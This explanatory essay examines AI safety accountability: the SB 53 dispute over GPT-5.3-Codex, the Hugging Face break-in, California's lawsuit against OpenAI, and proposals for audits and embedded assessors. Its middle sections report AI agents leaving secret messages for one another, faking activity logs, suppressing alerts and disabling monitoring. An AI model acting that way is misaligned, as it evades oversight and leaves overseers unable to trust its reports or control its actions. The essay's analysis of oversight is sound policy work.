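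The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the scheme that most resembles treaty reporting, on behalf of the G7 countries. Since 2025, companies have been able to volunteer answers to a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage the risks of advanced AI, and the OECD publishes the answers. Because the questions are the same for every company, it is harder for one to skip a subject unnoticed. But the scheme launched without the later stages of a treaty review. No committee questions the companies or publishes criticisms, and outsiders have nowhere to file a counter-report. Critics can publish one elsewhere, but people who read the company's answers may never see it.

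### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had been in force for a few weeks when an outside group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The company had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm.

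The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that this rating required special safeguards under the framework. OpenAI had committed to these safeguards for such models in case they acted deceptively, sabotaged safety research or hid their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

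The two sides disagreed first about what OpenAI had promised. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if they were, OpenAI had written them and could have clarified them before the release. When a company explains an unclear promise only once it needs to rely on the explanation, people may suspect that it chose the meaning that suited it. But OpenAI did publish its interpretation, so critics could challenge it.

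They also disagreed about what the model could do. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the new model as able to take on "long-running tasks", but this doesn't contradict the company's position, because the same passage describes a user steering the model as it works. An outsider could repeat OpenAI's tests only if the company gave enough detail, and could not repeat its experts' judgement at all.

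SB 53 also treats promises and statements differently. It protects statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, so OpenAI might avoid a penalty for wrongly claiming that it had followed its framework. The law has no similar exemption for failing to follow the framework. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading of the framework, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not necessarily be a defence.

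No court appears to have considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed, and apparently no public finding or penalty had followed by early December. The complaint led OpenAI to explain and defend its interpretation publicly, but it did so to a journalist, and no law required it to. Other developers could have learned from a published decision how to read similar promises in their own frameworks.

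Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company basically chooses its own safety plan, can change it when it needs to, and only has to follow it and be honest about it. But the law is hard to enforce when the plan is unclear.

### Incidents the law did not cover

The Hugging Face break-in in July exposed a larger gap. The incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and lawmakers narrowed some of these definitions late in the process so that only actual harm would count.

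The remaining kind of incident requires no injury. A model must deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Mission Local reports that METR found OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This looks closer to the legal definition than a simple break-in does, and the test was about hacking rather than deception. But an official would still have to show that the risk of catastrophe had increased, and a company initially decides whether its own incident qualifies.

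Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill that never became law, would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders had opposed that bill, but after the break-in they called on California to strengthen SB 53. State lawmakers also said it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following the law. The public would find it even harder to tell, because so many of the reports are confidential.

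California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could investigate anyway, because his powers do not depend on SB 53. His office opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena for information at the end of September. It also said it was monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

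California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests. It also states that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

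If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew about no more than a third of the cases. But OpenAI could have used a narrower definition in its public reports, and some of the other incidents may have been trivial. Bonta's office cannot easily settle this either. It accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the full set of incidents and answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An official with legal powers therefore seems to have learned that the figures differ, but little about the incidents that account for the difference.

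OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the complaint's allegations.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be

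80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

A court could count violations differently, such as one per misleading statement or per recipient, and arrive at a much larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could matter far more than the fines.

### When admissions become evidence

The lawsuit could also discourage candour. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. In October, OpenAI revealed that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise.

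Four advocacy groups made similar use of candid statements when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes the companies as "frank" about the dangers and quotes their chief executives at length. It also quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic could hardly have omitted that warning, because investors are entitled to know about such risks. But where disclosure is voluntary, the lawsuit gives a company's lawyers a stronger argument for saying less.

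Lawsuits like these make it riskier to admit a problem as well as to hide one, unless courts and regulators treat prompt disclosure more leniently than concealment. Bonta's complaint partly makes this distinction, because it criticises OpenAI for refusing to give details as well as for the incidents. SB 53 does not specify a lower penalty for admitting a violation, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation is.

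### Who would write the second report?

The financial audit is the oldest tool that reformers want to borrow. Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, check AI companies' safety claims at one of four levels of assurance. The lowest level matches the best current practice, in which auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the next level, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more internal information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Nobody yet knows how to do this for an AI company, and Brundage and colleagues call for research into it.

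Reporting the level would help readers avoid the common mistake of giving equal weight to all audits that find nothing wrong. Such a finding is worth much more from an auditor who spent months examining internal records than from one who read a few documents.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people can move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent work on paying auditors in ways that make them less dependent on the company. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. These inspections resemble the rechecks in Gujarat, though losing accreditation is a slower punishment than losing part of the next fee.

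A narrower proposal is to check only whether a company has followed its own framework. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues cite 2025 work by Homewood and colleagues for the view that openness lets independent reviewers find violations and reassures a company's board and safety staff. Illinois now requires this kind of review. It would have suited the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because a reviewer could have asked OpenAI before the release which conditions triggered the extra safeguards. But a reviewer who checks only compliance will approve weak safeguards if they are the ones the company promised.

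Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose placing assessors inside the company, with access like that of employees who do similar work. Two early attempts show why assessors' time and access matter. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 had only three weeks. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis.

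The paper recommends continuous assessment because a short visit covers only what the assessors have time to request. A company that denied them information would have to give its reasons. The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every three months, listing any recommendations the company had not yet dealt with. The company could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the assessors would state whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

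The developer would then have to reply publicly, explaining which recommendations it would adopt and how, and later report its progress. This is the follow-up stage of treaty review, with a deadline of months instead of years. Serious disputes would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government.

Independent testers could also use more protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours, which shield people who study AI systems in good faith and follow accepted practices. They would limit this protection so that careless testers who cause harm remain liable. A safe harbour doesn't give anyone access to internal models or records, but it costs little and lets outsiders choose what to test and publish.

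This table compares three of the proposals.

| | Audits | Assessors inside the company | Legal protection for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The company, under rules against shopping around | The company that hosts them | Testers choose themselves |
| Who pays? | Undecided, but auditors should depend less on the company | To be settled so as to protect independence | Testers or their funders |
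| Who lets them in? | The company | The company, which must explain refusals | Nobody, if the model is public |
| Who publishes? | Auditors and the company, often in summary | The assessors, at least quarterly | The testers |
| Must the company respond? | It may correct factual errors | Yes, with a public plan | No |

Under a law like Illinois's, which requires a compliance audit, the developer still chooses the auditor and would normally pay them.

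### How much should the public see?

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors and companies publish summaries or redacted versions, while the board, the executives and sometimes a regulator read the full report. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want detailed public reports, with only narrow exceptions. A summary protects secrets better, but readers have to trust the auditor's judgement. A detailed report lets other experts find mistakes, including the kind METR made when it relied on Anthropic's account of its staff survey.

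A narrow right to redact might not have changed METR's November 2026 review much, because even a strict rule might let Anthropic withhold evidence that could speed up other developers' research. A second reviewer might help more with such evidence by reading the unredacted report and stating publicly whether it supports the conclusions. A regulator or an independent oversight body could choose the second reviewer, so the company would not control both reviewers.

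Companies also worry about what happens to an assessor's notes. Charnock, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may uncover wrongdoing that creates legal risks, and want clear procedures for disclosures that a court or official demands. Bonta's lawsuit makes this a practical concern. If the state can subpoena an assessor's records, the company has a reason to show the assessor less. But if an agreement kept those records from the state, a company could use friendly assessors to make damaging evidence harder for the state to obtain.

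So far these arrangements depend on the companies' goodwill. After Amodei made the commitment for Anthropic, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators similar access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Companies have weakened voluntary promises before, but SB 53 offers a simple way to make this one last longer. If a large developer committed in its safety framework to give assessors regular access and to reply to them, it would have to comply or face a penalty. It could still remove the commitment later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

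### Do developers have much reason to mislead?

How much to spend on outside checking depends partly on how tempted companies are to mislead. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues emphasise what developers gain from openness about their internal use of AI. Developers want regulators to believe they manage risks well, and may want to look more responsible than their rivals. A company that examines its riskiest practices can also correct them before they cause an incident or prompt an investigation.

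These benefits go mostly to developers with good practices. A company with weak monitoring may prefer to fix it quietly, or to wait, because an honest description would immediately draw criticism. The paper concedes that it may be impossible to remove companies' fear of reputational harm, and that regulators may still find a practice worrying when it is disclosed privately. OpenAI's experience since July gives other companies little reason to expect credit for being frank.

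A developer that doesn't intend to mislead can still leave out what it never thought to measure. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues observe that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what a company should disclose about models it uses internally. They suggest asking how long these models work without human direction, what share of the changes to the company's main training systems a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make the models fool the software that monitors them.

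They would give the more sensitive answers only to regulators and trusted reviewers, and publish summaries. The public could not then check the most important claims, but questions like these would still make the confidential reports easier to test. An employee who works on the training systems might know that "an expert reviews 90 percent of changes" is false, but "we review important changes" could mean almost anything. SB 53 protects an employee with that kind of responsibility for safety who tells the attorney general. It also forbids the company to make a materially misleading claim about how it manages catastrophic risk, even in a private report.
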